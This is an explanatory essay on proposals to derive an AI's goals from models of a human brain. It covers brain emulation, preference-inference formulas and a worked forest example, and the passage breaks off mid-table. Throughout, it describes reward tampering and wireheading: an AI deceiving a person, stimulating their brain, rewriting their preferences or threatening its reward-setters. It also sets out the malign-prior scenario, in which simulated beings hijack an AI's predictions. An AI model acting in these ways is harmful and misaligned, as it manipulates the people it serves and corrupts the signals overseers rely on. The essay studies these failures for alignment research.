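# Defining human preferences from models of the brain, and the problem of wireheading

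## The proposal, and what wireheading means for it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some proposals would derive those goals from the human brain. Researchers would build a mathematical model of a person's brain, use it to work out what that person wants, and have an AI bring it about. Nobody has carried out such a scheme. Most of the work on it is philosophy and mathematics, though engineers have begun to feed recorded brain signals into AI systems. All these proposals face a hazard called wireheading, in which the AI raises the brain's own signal of pleasure or success, by electrode, drug or some subtler means, and leaves the things the person cared about as they were.

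### Why look in the brain at all

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, collected evidence that people would answer badly if asked what they want. In one experiment, researchers showed each man two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and asked which was more attractive. They then handed him the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes, by sleight of hand, they gave him the other one. Very few men noticed. Those who missed the swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, for example by praising a smile when the woman they had picked was solemn. A patient whose brain hemispheres no longer communicated also gave a false reason for his behavior. Experimenters flashed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up and left. When they asked him why, he said that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

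The experiments suggest that a fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence that the speaker consulted any preference in giving it. A preference formed by glancing at a stranger's face is slight, and a man who doesn't notice that the faces were swapped may still know that he wants his children to be safe. But a very powerful AI would need far more detail than broad wishes like that one.

Preferences are hard to infer from people's choices, because choices shift with the wording of the options and no single consistent ranking fits them all. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that this happens because the brain seems to contain several systems for assigning value. A "model-free" system repeats actions that were rewarded before, even when the new situation barely resembles the old one. A "model-based" system predicts an action's outcome and values that outcome, which is slower and takes more computation.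 If people would, on reflection, endorse only the model-based system's valuations, then their behaviour mixes preference with error, and someone who could examine these systems directly might be able to separate the two. Muehlhauser and Helm raise the possibility that a consistent set of values lies behind the inconsistent behaviour, but they say that neuroscientists had only begun to work out how the brain encodes value.

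A recent version of the argument, in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), starts from the premise that all voluntary action originates in brain activity. Words and ratings therefore reflect only part of that activity, and brain recordings might capture confidence, hesitation or felt value that the ratings leave out. A brain probably does hold more information than behaviour reveals, but some of the extra information will concern effort or mood, and somebody still has to decide which part of it counts as what the person wants.

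### Preferences, utility functions and brain models

In this literature, a preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, whatever the person feels or believes. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, takes the outcomes to be entire histories of the world, so people can care about distant places and about what happens after their death. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the matching account of satisfaction, in which a preference that something be true is satisfied if and only if it is true. A woman who wants her shipwrecked brother to live has her preference satisfied if he swims ashore, even if she never hears news of him.

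A utility function assigns a number to every possible history, with higher numbers for more preferred histories. An AI can use these numbers to weigh risks, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It can also add one person's welfare to another's. A ranking alone does not allow either calculation. Oesterheld states, but sets aside, a known problem with adding welfare across people. Doubling every number in one person's utility function doubles that person's weight in the sum, even though their ranking stays the same. This problem does not arise when the AI serves only one person.

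Economists and game theorists usually take utility functions as given and treat the players as outside the game. Oesterheld counters that people are part of the physical world they have preferences about. The laws of physics don't specify which parts of that world are agents or what those agents want, so anyone who wants a complete definition of preferences must work out the utility functions from the physical structure.

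A brain model is a mathematical object that predicts a particular brain's states or outputs from its inputs. It has to get that one brain right, including its mistakes. Today's large general-purpose AI models also produce human-sounding answers, but Donoso remarks that they approximate an idealised human who is both knowledgeable and helpful, rather than any individual. A brain model's predictions are about cells or speech, not preferences, so deriving a utility function from them is a separate task.

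### Wireheading a person, and tampering with a reward

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their own brains. Tomasik (2014) uses it for any faking of an organism's reward signals, whether by drugs or wires. Wireheading a person means raising their pleasure or reward signal directly, without bringing about what the signal normally tracks. For instance, relief normally tracks escape from danger, so a drug that produced relief while the danger remained would be a small case of wireheading.

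AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" for something an AI does to itself. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns to act so as to make a number, its reward, as large as possible. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares an agent that can distort its own inputs to observe a higher reward with the rat pressing the bar. The more exact term is reward tampering, an AI's interference with the signal that measures its success. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms. An agent may alter the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a number, or corrupt the information the rule uses. They exclude cases where the agent merely exploits a badly written rule. They say an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering (a goal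 it pursues as a means to reward) when it can interfere and doing so increases the reward it observes.

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong says an AI is wireheading when it seizes a measuring channel that is much narrower than the thing it was supposed to measure. He imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It is wireheading if it rewrites its internal counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or builds a pressurised dome around every barometer. If it floods the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible but isn't wireheading, because the pressure really has gone up. Armstrong concedes that there is no sharp line, since the domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet. Whether something counts as wireheading also depends, in his account, on the intended goal. If the designers had cared only about the barometer readings, the domes would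 be a success.

Small systems that take feedback from a person's brain already exist. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a 2025 paper on robot control, describes an agent that learns partly from a human observer's EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. A decoder estimates the probability that the observer perceives the robot's current action as a mistake, and the system converts that estimate into reward. The success rate rose from 0.22 without the brain signal to 0.37 at the best weighting and fell to 0.14 at the heaviest, but the spread around each figure is so wide that neither change is strong evidence of an effect. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG feedback to refine pictures over several rounds, with a decoder that is 80.68% accurate. With GPT-4o as the image generator, the share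 of pictures that users found satisfactory rose from 64.76% at the first attempt to 92.38%, while average human ratings rose more modestly, from 3.67 to 4.16 out of 5.

Donoso would bring such signals into the training of large models. His formula, which a model learns to maximise on average over prompts *x* and responses *y*, comes down to:

score(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + α · *B*(*x*, *y*) − β · drift

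Here *r* is the usual reward, learned from people's stated preferences. *B* is a number derived from a valuation signal in the brain, which researchers measure or predict, and α is the weight on *B*. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour.

In all of these, the brain serves as one of the AI's sensors, as the barometer did. An AI that could act on the brain directly would meet both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions, because it could raise the reading and the reading is its reward. Stimulating the person would then be reward tampering. Present systems are harmless in this respect because one can only move a robot and the other can only redraw a picture. Donoso's method collects its recordings before the finished model goes into use, although he also imagines later systems that adjust their answers to a user's stress or attention during use. Mild reward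 tampering may not require brain readings. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to collect more "likes". If true, this would already be reward tampering by a system meant to serve useful content.

Wireheading is a worse problem with a brain than with a barometer, because a brain does more than register a measurement. It takes in evidence, forms beliefs from it and evaluates what it believes, so it serves as part of the reward function as well as the sensor. An AI could feed it false evidence, control the output of the evaluation, or change the standards the brain uses. One reply to Armstrong's post includes this last option, listing the preferences of the user who gives feedback among the things an agent might tamper with.

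An AI can wirehead people even if it doesn't tamper with its own reward signal. Muehlhauser and Helm consider an AI that has no such signal, only a goal about the state of the world. If the goal is human pleasure, the AI might use drugs or surgery to attach as much pleasure as possible to every sensation. If the goal is to satisfy human desires, rewiring everybody to want only to lie on the ground may be easier than building a world that suits their existing desires. Tomasik argues, tentatively, that a sophisticated agent would refuse to fake its own success, because it would judge the plan by its current utility function and see that the plan achieves nothing in the world. This argument does not protect people here, because stimulating or rewiring them does change the world, and the result scores highly under the AI's current utility function.

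### Porter's programme and the stages of a scheme

Mitchell Porter, a contributor to online debates about safe AI, gave the research programme a compact statement in 2012. He had in mind an earlier idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Porter broke the task into three steps: find out how human beings actually make their choices, idealise that decision procedure by its own criteria, and use the result as the value system of an AI. He assigned the first step to cognitive neuroscience and the second to the theory of how an agent should reason about its own decisions. Only at the third does anyone build the AI. His illustration was an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. One would work out the worm's utility function or decision procedure, settle how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the machine.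 Humans are much harder, Porter granted, and bring new factors into the first two steps, but he saw no fundamental difference. (He was also objecting to plans that hand the whole job to simulated researchers.)

The outline is clear, and perhaps a little deceptive, since finding the human decision procedure covers several tasks that can fail separately. Spelled out, a scheme has to do the following, roughly in this order:

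1. Model the brain, so that the AI has something that predicts what this person's brain will do.
2. Infer preferences, by redescribing the modelled cells as a decision algorithm, that is, in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices, and by telling preference apart from error.
3. Choose the signal. The motivational pull of a thing and the pleasure it gives depend on partly separate brain systems, and the recordings alone cannot settle which of them, if either, counts as preference.
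4. Fix what the preference refers to, so that a wish about the world does not become a wish about one's own experiences.
5. Guard against change, so that the AI cannot satisfy people by altering what they want.
6. Idealise, replacing present preferences with those the person would reach under better conditions of thought. Muehlhauser and Helm's example is Mary, who wants cake and wishes that she didn't.

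### The forest case

A small example can illustrate every stage. It adapts a character, Anna, from *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018), a short paper about the difference between having one's preferences fulfilled and believing that they are. In the paper, Anna has made preserving the environment her main goal in life. She has read books and statistics, visited conservation areas and the Arctic, and talked to experts and politicians, and all of this has left traces in her brain.

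In the forest case, Anna wants one particular forest to survive. Her utility function gives 1 to any history in which it survives and 0 to any in which it is lost. An AI that takes its goal from her brain can do one of four things. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Action | What the AI does | Chance that the forest survives | Effect on Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Works to save the forest | 0.6 | She stays accurately informed |
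| Deceive | Feeds her false evidence that the forest is safe | 0.1 | She believes the evidence |
| Stimulate | Drives her brain's pleasure circuits | 0.1 | She feels intense pleasure; her memories are as before |
| Rewrite | Alters her preferences | 0.1 | She wants whatever is already so |

Protect leaves a 0.4 chance that the forest is lost, and Anna, who is accurately informed, knows this. Under Stimulate she keeps her memories, so she still has good reason to think the forest is probably doomed, but she feels wonderful anyway. Rewrite changes what Anna wants without giving her false evidence, so if loggers are clearing the forest, she comes to want it cleared.

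The forest does equally badly under Deceive, Stimulate and Rewrite, so a scheme can rank one above another only because of what it reads from Anna's brain or which version of Anna it consults.

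## Obtaining a mathematical model of a particular brain

An AI that takes its goal from Anna's brain first needs a model of that brain. Researchers could define her mathematically by a long record of what she has seen and done. They could measure her brain cell by cell, or train a statistical model to predict her behavior and ignore the anatomy. June Ku, who also proposes deriving an AI's goal from brains, skips this stage by assuming a complete causal model.

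### Defining a person by their behaviour

Christiano (2012) took the first route in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, because he wanted an AI to work out what a person would decide in a favourable environment. He imagined putting someone in a box and recording everything that goes in and comes out. The mathematical model of the person is then "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior", in the words of the later discussion thread *What is paul-boxing?*.

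"Simplest" has an exact meaning here. A program counts as a candidate if, given the inputs Anna had received up to any moment in the record, it prints the output she gave next. The definition picks out the shortest candidate:

Anna = the shortest program *p* such that *p*(*i*₁, …, *i*ₜ) = *o*ₜ for every moment *t* in the record

where the *i*'s are her inputs and the *o*'s her outputs. This way of measuring simplicity comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program can do much better than contain the whole list.

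The definition needs a rule like this because infinitely many programs fit any finite record. One of them stores the record, plays it back and then prints zeros forever. It is useless as a model of Anna, and it is very long because it contains the whole record. A program that captures the regularities behind her behaviour can be much shorter, and it keeps making sensible predictions after the record ends. Theorists usually turn length into probability by halving a program's weight for each extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

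Even this step has technical difficulties. A program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most the length of a translation program, but with a finite record that could change which of two candidates is shorter. No procedure can reliably find the shortest program, either. Testing candidates requires running them, some never stop, and no general method distinguishes those from the ones that are merely slow. A real AI would have to use an approximation.

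Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already raised a more serious worry, which is that the shortest program may not be a description of the person at all. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of Anna's behaviour may consist mainly of that description, plus directions for finding her in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of physics and the starting conditions take 10,000 bits and the directions take another 1,000. A free-standing description of her brain that spent a single bit on each of its 86 billion neurons would be almost eight million times longer. (If the laws involve chance, the program must also list how the chance events turned out, and it may lose its advantage.)

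The universe program would fit the record perfectly, but nobody would learn anything about Anna in particular from it. The AI also couldn't use it to find out how she would answer a new question. The program can ignore its inputs because it gets her answers by rerunning the history in which she gave them, and that history contains no answer to a question nobody asked her.

Christiano's other main hazard is that the shortest program may describe a world in which a more powerful agent is simulating Anna. That agent could predict what she will say and, if it also controls her simulated surroundings, change it without her noticing. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this idea for the Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by length. Very short programs can describe universes with orderly laws, and some of those universes produce beings who pursue goals and gradually gain control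 of their surroundings. Each program must also specify an output channel, such as the state of one cell in a grid, read at a fixed rate. Beings who guess the channel can write whatever they like to it. They could reproduce Anna's record, so that their universe stays among the candidates, and depart from it once an AI begins to act on the predictions. The AI would then follow their instructions as if they were Anna's.

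This sounds fantastical, and people who have thought hard about it disagree. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* moves some way towards Christiano's view from an earlier position that there was no real attack. The argument for that position was that if correct reasoning gives serious weight to our living in a simulation whose owners interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too.

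The objection from uncomputability is a weaker defence of a practical scheme, because a real AI would use a computable approximation, which beings inside a program might also compute. However, an approximation could penalise long running times, which would count heavily against programs that simulate an entire universe to get one woman's answers. Christiano allowed that such changes might remove some of the hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

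Another worry is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong specification would yield something quite unlike the person. The reply in *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently from Christiano himself, is that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if small mistakes in the model produce bad predictions, observations will quickly rule out the mistaken models. That seems right for mistakes that show up in the record, but not all of them do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds far less information than it would take to specify the brain that produced it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. Christiano's record would be much richer than a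 diary, but it may contain nothing about what Anna would want if saving the forest meant flooding a village, which an AI might need to know.

The same reply says the boxed-person definition is mostly superseded and recommends less direct targets, such as telling the AI to ask people when the time comes. On that view, a definition of a human mind should not be used to spell out values directly.

### Measuring the brain cell by cell

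Zanichelli and colleagues call a model like the diary imitator a simulation, because it matches outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. To build one, researchers first record activity in the living brain, often with fluorescent molecules that brighten when a neuron is active. They then make a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome. To do this, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. Finally, researchers model the network on a computer and adjust the unknown quantities until the modelled neurons behave like the recorded ones.

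The mapping destroys the brain, so a scheme meant to serve Anna while she is alive could not use it on her. It would have to combine maps of other people's brains with measurements taken from outside her skull, and neither EEG nor fMRI (which tracks blood flow) can resolve single neurons. Nobody is close to having a map of a human brain anyway. The table below draws on Zanichelli and colleagues, with neuron counts from the companion *Research Report* (2025).

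| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Cells recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half of all neurons | Crawling, and steering towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in a female and a male | Single cells across roughly the top third of the brain | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
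| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to about a million, or 1% | Detailed circuits for parts of the cortex, with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Simplified networks, run to test the hardware |

In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

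The largest complete map is of the male fruit fly. It was made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners, and presented in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). It covers over 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. One of the studies published with the map is fairly close to the subject of preference. Its researchers traced taste receptors on the fly's legs, wings and mouthparts into the brain, and found circuits that help the fly judge whether food is safe and decide whether to eat it. One of them called the resulting diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool". Researchers can use it to choose which neurons to manipulate in the next experiment, but they still need the experiment to establish what those neurons do.

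Cost is an obstacle to mapping a human brain, but it may shrink. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) plots a decline towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Most of the saving has to come from making it cheaper to correct the errors software makes when tracing neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading a further $7–21 billion. AI methods have since cut key error rates at least tenfold, which gives the projected decline some support, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain.

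Work on the fly gives some reason for optimism about getting from a wiring map to a working model. Researchers simulated the fly's whole brain from its wiring map, using very simple neurons that add up incoming signals, slowly leak charge and fire at a threshold. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, a post about this work, concludes that the wiring alone constrains the simulation quite tightly.

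Results from the worm are less encouraging. When researchers activated its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not flow as the wiring map predicted, because worm neurons also communicate by chemicals released outside the synapses. Electron microscopy captures very little of this chemistry. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, so an average of other people's brains may be a poor model of Anna's.

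### The worm test

Mitchell Porter's example of an AI friendly to *C. elegans* is a fair test of the approach, because biologists know this nervous system better than any other. The traditional count is 302 neurons (Zanichelli and colleagues count 300), and mapping them took over ten years in the 1970s and 80s, as Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* recounts. Biologists also know a good deal about behaviour that looks like preference. The worm crawls towards salt, seeks out a favoured temperature and learns to approach smells it has encountered with food. Males will leave food to search for mates. Experimenters have found neurons that combine several smells into a signal of valence, meaning how attractive or repellent they are.

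The computer models capture only a little of this. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling, but its signals run only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the worm senses nothing. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends sensory signals back to the neurons. It has 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it reproduces the zigzag path by which a worm approaches a chemical. Only five of its neurons were checked against electrical recordings from real cells, and the others were estimated from neurons with similar functions. The connections were then adjusted until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. No simulation yet includes the worm's neuropeptides, more than 300 signalling molecules that act on its neurons over seconds to hours.

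Nobody appears to have derived a worm's preferences from this work. The worm chapter in Zanichelli and colleagues covers recordings, maps and models of movement, but reports no utility function or ranking of outcomes. Perhaps few people have tried, since worm researchers mostly have other aims. But BAAIWorm suggests that better biology would not be enough. A researcher can trace the simulated worm's approach to the chemical through every neuron and muscle and still not know whether the worm wants the chemical or the food that usually comes with it. It may want nothing, and turn more often when the concentration falls. An AI trying to satisfy the worm's preferences would have to know, because it should provide salt if the worm wants the chemical and bacteria if it wants food.

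Human brain emulation may also come too late for any plan that needs an emulation of Anna before the AI can have a goal. Porter himself predicted that nonhuman AI would probably exist before anyone could emulate a human brain.

### Predicting without anatomy

The remaining route is less demanding because it doesn't require describing the cells involved. A statistical model can learn from many examples to predict what a brain or a person will do next, and such models already exist.

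Simeon and colleagues, whose 2024 work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, trained several kinds of neural network to predict the activity of worm neurons. They pooled recordings from 284 worms, using the first half of each recording for training and the second half for testing. The networks predicted activity reasonably well for up to about 20 seconds. Error fell steadily as the researchers added data, and from this trend they estimated that predicting 180 time steps (about two minutes) instead of 20 would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks receive no information about what the worm senses, which must account for some of the difficulty.

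d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) built TRIBE, a model that predicts people's fMRI responses to films from the picture, sound and dialogue. It won that year's Algonauts competition, in which teams predicted the responses of four people to films outside the training data. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the measured responses, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the scans, which no model can predict. Even a model with a perfect score would only predict what fMRI can detect, which is the combined activity of very large groups of neurons in people lying still and watching a screen.

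*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices instead of their brain activity. The researchers made it by further training Llama 3.1, an existing large language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts record more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in gambling games, memory tests and similar tasks. Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data were not used in training, and in nearly every experiment it was more accurate than the models psychologists had designed for the task. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story for a familiar problem.

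Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, replied that a system can predict people's choices without working as people do. They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven, and that it would produce reaction times of a millisecond. This is a serious criticism for psychology, because cognitive models are meant to explain. An alignment scheme might tolerate a predictor that works differently from people if its predictions are right, but the digit test shows that some are wrong, and the errors appear when the task moves away from the training data. An AI considering new ways to protect or manipulate Anna would need predictions about situations that no experiment has covered. Centaur also learned from tens of thousands of strangers, so its only information specific to an individual is the few choices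 in that person's transcript.

Suppose that one of these routes succeeds completely, and the AI has a program that predicts Anna's every word and movement in any situation. It can now predict how she will respond to each of the four actions in the forest case. If it protects the forest, she will say that the forest is safe only if it survives, which has a probability of 0.6. If it deceives her, she will certainly say that the forest is safe, although its chance of survival is 0.1. If it stimulates her, she will report feeling wonderful, and if it rewrites her, she will say that things are just as she wants them. These predictions are all correct, but the AI cannot rank the actions from them alone. If it scores the actions by what Anna will say about the forest, Deceive scores highest. The AI can even use the program to help deceive her, by testing false evidence on it until it finds some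 that convinces her.

The predictor gives what Anna will do, and someone still has to supply a rule that leads from there to what she wants.

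## Inferring what the modelled brain wants

Caspar Oesterheld, June Ku and Vanessa Kosoy have each proposed a rule for deriving a utility function from a physical system. All three treat the system as roughly rational and select the goal that makes the best sense of it.

### Oesterheld's rule

Oesterheld begins with how one might study a very odd organism. One would put it in different surroundings and watch what it does to them. If some quantity tends to rise wherever the organism goes, the organism may want it to rise. But some quantities rise anyway. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases almost everywhere, so nobody concludes that an animal wants more of it. With enough ingenuity, one can also invent a complicated goal to fit anything the organism does. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is meant to handle both problems:

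P(*u* | *a*) = P(*a* | *u*) · P(*u*) / P(*a*)

Here *a* is a physical structure at a particular time, such as Anna's brain this morning, and *u* is a candidate utility function. The left-hand side is the degree to which *u* counts as Anna's. Oesterheld concedes that this is a strange probability, because a physical world contains the structure but no hidden "true intention" for the guess to match. He therefore imagines that some entity chose the structure on purpose. P(*a* | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would pick exactly this structure. It is high if the structure serves *u* well and few others would serve it equally well, since the probabilities of all the possible choices must add up to 1. It is therefore low when *u* is entropy, which many other structures would increase just as much.

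P(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the brain. Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions, which is meant to make contrived goals less probable. P(*a*) is the sum of P(*a* | *u*) · P(*u*) over every possible goal, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two candidates. According to *u*₁, what matters is that the forest survives. According to *u*₂, what matters is that Anna feels that it is safe. Each has a prior of 0.5. The evidence is one feature of Anna's brain, a habit of paying a ranger to check the facts when she hears good news about the forest. A chooser who wanted the forest to survive would have a use for this habit, because it lets Anna act when the good news is false. A chooser who only wanted her to feel at ease would have less use for it, because a check can spoil the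 good news. Let the two likelihoods be 0.08 and 0.02. (Both are small because there are many other ways to build a brain.) Then:

P(*u*₁ | habit) = (0.08 × 0.5) / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

The other 0.2 goes to *u*₂, and by the standard of *u*₂ there is nothing wrong with deceiving Anna.

The prior could easily cancel this result. If the description of *u*₂ were two bits shorter, its prior would be four times as high, and both goals would end up with a probability of 0.5. It is hard to say which description is shorter, since one has to define a forest and the other a feeling, and the answer may depend on the programming language. More evidence would help, since ten independent habits that each favoured *u*₁ by four to one would together favour it by about a million to one.

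The likelihoods are harder to specify. They depend on what a rational agent would do, and philosophers still disagree about whether such an agent should consider only what its action causes or also what the action is evidence for. Oesterheld calls the priors ultimately subjective and says that nobody can compute the whole formula, even for the simple grid worlds in which he states it. He also worries that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the result, which nobody can check without computing the formula.

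His rule reverses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) uses a simpler standard of rationality, under which a system counts as having a goal if we can treat it as trying to maximise the probability of some event. This standard suits Anna well because her utility function depends on a single event.

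### Ku's decision algorithm

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents Ku's proposal as a computer program. The program assumes unlimited computing power, which no real computer could have, and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, describes how each variable depends on others, so that one can work out what would happen if one of them were changed. The program first attributes a decision algorithm to each brain.

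A mapping from brain states to decision states links the two descriptions. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires two ways of using this mapping to give the same result for every brain state. Suppose Anna reads that loggers have applied for a permit. The first way is to let her brain run until she acts, then translate what happened into a choice, such as phoning the ranger. The second is to translate her brain state as she reads into a belief that the forest is in danger and a wish that it survive, then let the decision algorithm calculate what to do. The calculation must also result in phoning the ranger.

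Many mappings could pass this test, including ones contrived to pass it, so Ku ranks the candidates. A good decision algorithm compresses the brain's workings, describing in a few rules what would otherwise take a huge table of states. Its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and its choices serve its preferences, including higher-order preferences about what to value or how to decide. It also explains as much of the brain as possible, because an algorithm that covered only the blink reflex could be short and perfectly rational. Ku calls the preference for rational interpretations "charity", a philosophical term for interpreting people in the way that makes them most sensible.

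The finished program would take a model of the world and a set of brain models, find each brain's decision algorithm, correct the resulting values by the brain's own standards and combine them into one goal. Ku knows of only one part that is uncomputable, the length of the shortest program for an object, and would replace it with a finite approximation. The rest is computable in principle, but Ku describes the amount of computation as "super-duper exponentially exponential". To find a decision algorithm, the program has to consider a brain's responses to all possible inputs. Even if each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans* could only be on or off, the worm would have about 10⁹¹ possible brain states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

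When Ku described the code, about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test. The program is best understood as a very exact definition. That has some value, because a critic can point to the line that seems wrong, but no computer could use it to find out what Anna wants.

### PreDCA

Kosoy's proposal is an alignment protocol, PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. An AI that followed it would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing, decide which of them is its user, and then try to maximise that user's utility function. *PreDCA*, another writer's overview of a talk by Kosoy, gives the formula for working out what an agent wants. It starts from a measure of how well an agent *G* serves a utility function *U*:

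*g*(*G* | *U*) = −log Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(*G*\*)]

*G*\* is the agent's actual policy, meaning the rule that takes it from everything it has seen so far to its next action, and π is a policy drawn at random. The expression in brackets is the event that the random policy does at least as well as the real one. If this hardly ever happens, the agent is very good at getting *U*, and *g* is large. The probability that *U* is the agent's utility function is then proportional to

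2^(−*K*(*U*)) / Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(*G*\*)]

where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. Suppose that one random policy in 1,024 protects the forest as well as Anna does, and one in 256 is as good at making her feel that it is safe. With logarithms to base 2, *g* is 10 for *u*₁ and 8 for *u*₂. If the two descriptions are equally long, *u*₁ is four times as probable as *u*₂, and the answer is 0.8 again.

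PreDCA's formula closely resembles Oesterheld's. The numerator is a prior that favours simple goals, and dividing by the probability of luck takes the place of his likelihood. But his likelihood is the probability that a rational chooser would have picked Anna, while PreDCA measures how hard it would be to match her by chance. Ku also favours simplicity, but applies it to the description of the whole decision algorithm, including beliefs.

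The penalty for complexity is meant to exclude trivial cases. A table does extremely well by a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but the function would have to include a full description of the table, which makes it complex. Subtracting *K*(*U*) from *g* gives a score for how much like an agent something is, and PreDCA uses this score to choose a model of the user. Infinitely many programs would produce the behaviour the AI has seen from Anna, and the AI picks the one with the highest score.

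A separate problem is that the theory behind PreDCA rules out some human preferences. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel attach value to the computations that the physical world carries out. In their mathematics, a description of the world can establish that a computation happens, but never that one doesn't, so they allow only preferences for which additional computations never make things worse. A selfish agent must then regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome extra copies of itself. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Many people would disagree, because they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. If Anna would rather have no forest than a forest full of animals in agony, the theory cannot represent her preference. Reviewing the paper about a year later, one of its authors called this the strongest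 objection and said that every known solution means "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

The three rules above all assume that Anna is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is everything that turns a goal into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Behaviour is a policy π, which assigns an action to every situation, and the pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. They also suppose that the AI already knows the policy completely, as it would if it had a perfect predictor of Anna, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her.

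Any reward function can fit Anna's actual behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. There is always at least one such planner, which ignores the reward and outputs what Anna does. The table shows four readings of Anna. All of them predict the same letters, donations and payments to the ranger, but they imply very different instructions for the AI.

| Reading of Anna | Score of Protect | Score of Deceive, Stimulate or Rewrite |
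|---|---|---|
| Rational, and wants the forest to survive | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Anti-rational: wants the forest gone, and always picks the action that is worst for that goal | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Has no goal, only a fixed habit for every situation | 0 | 0 |
| Gets a reward of 1 whenever she does what she in fact does | Always the maximum | Always the maximum |

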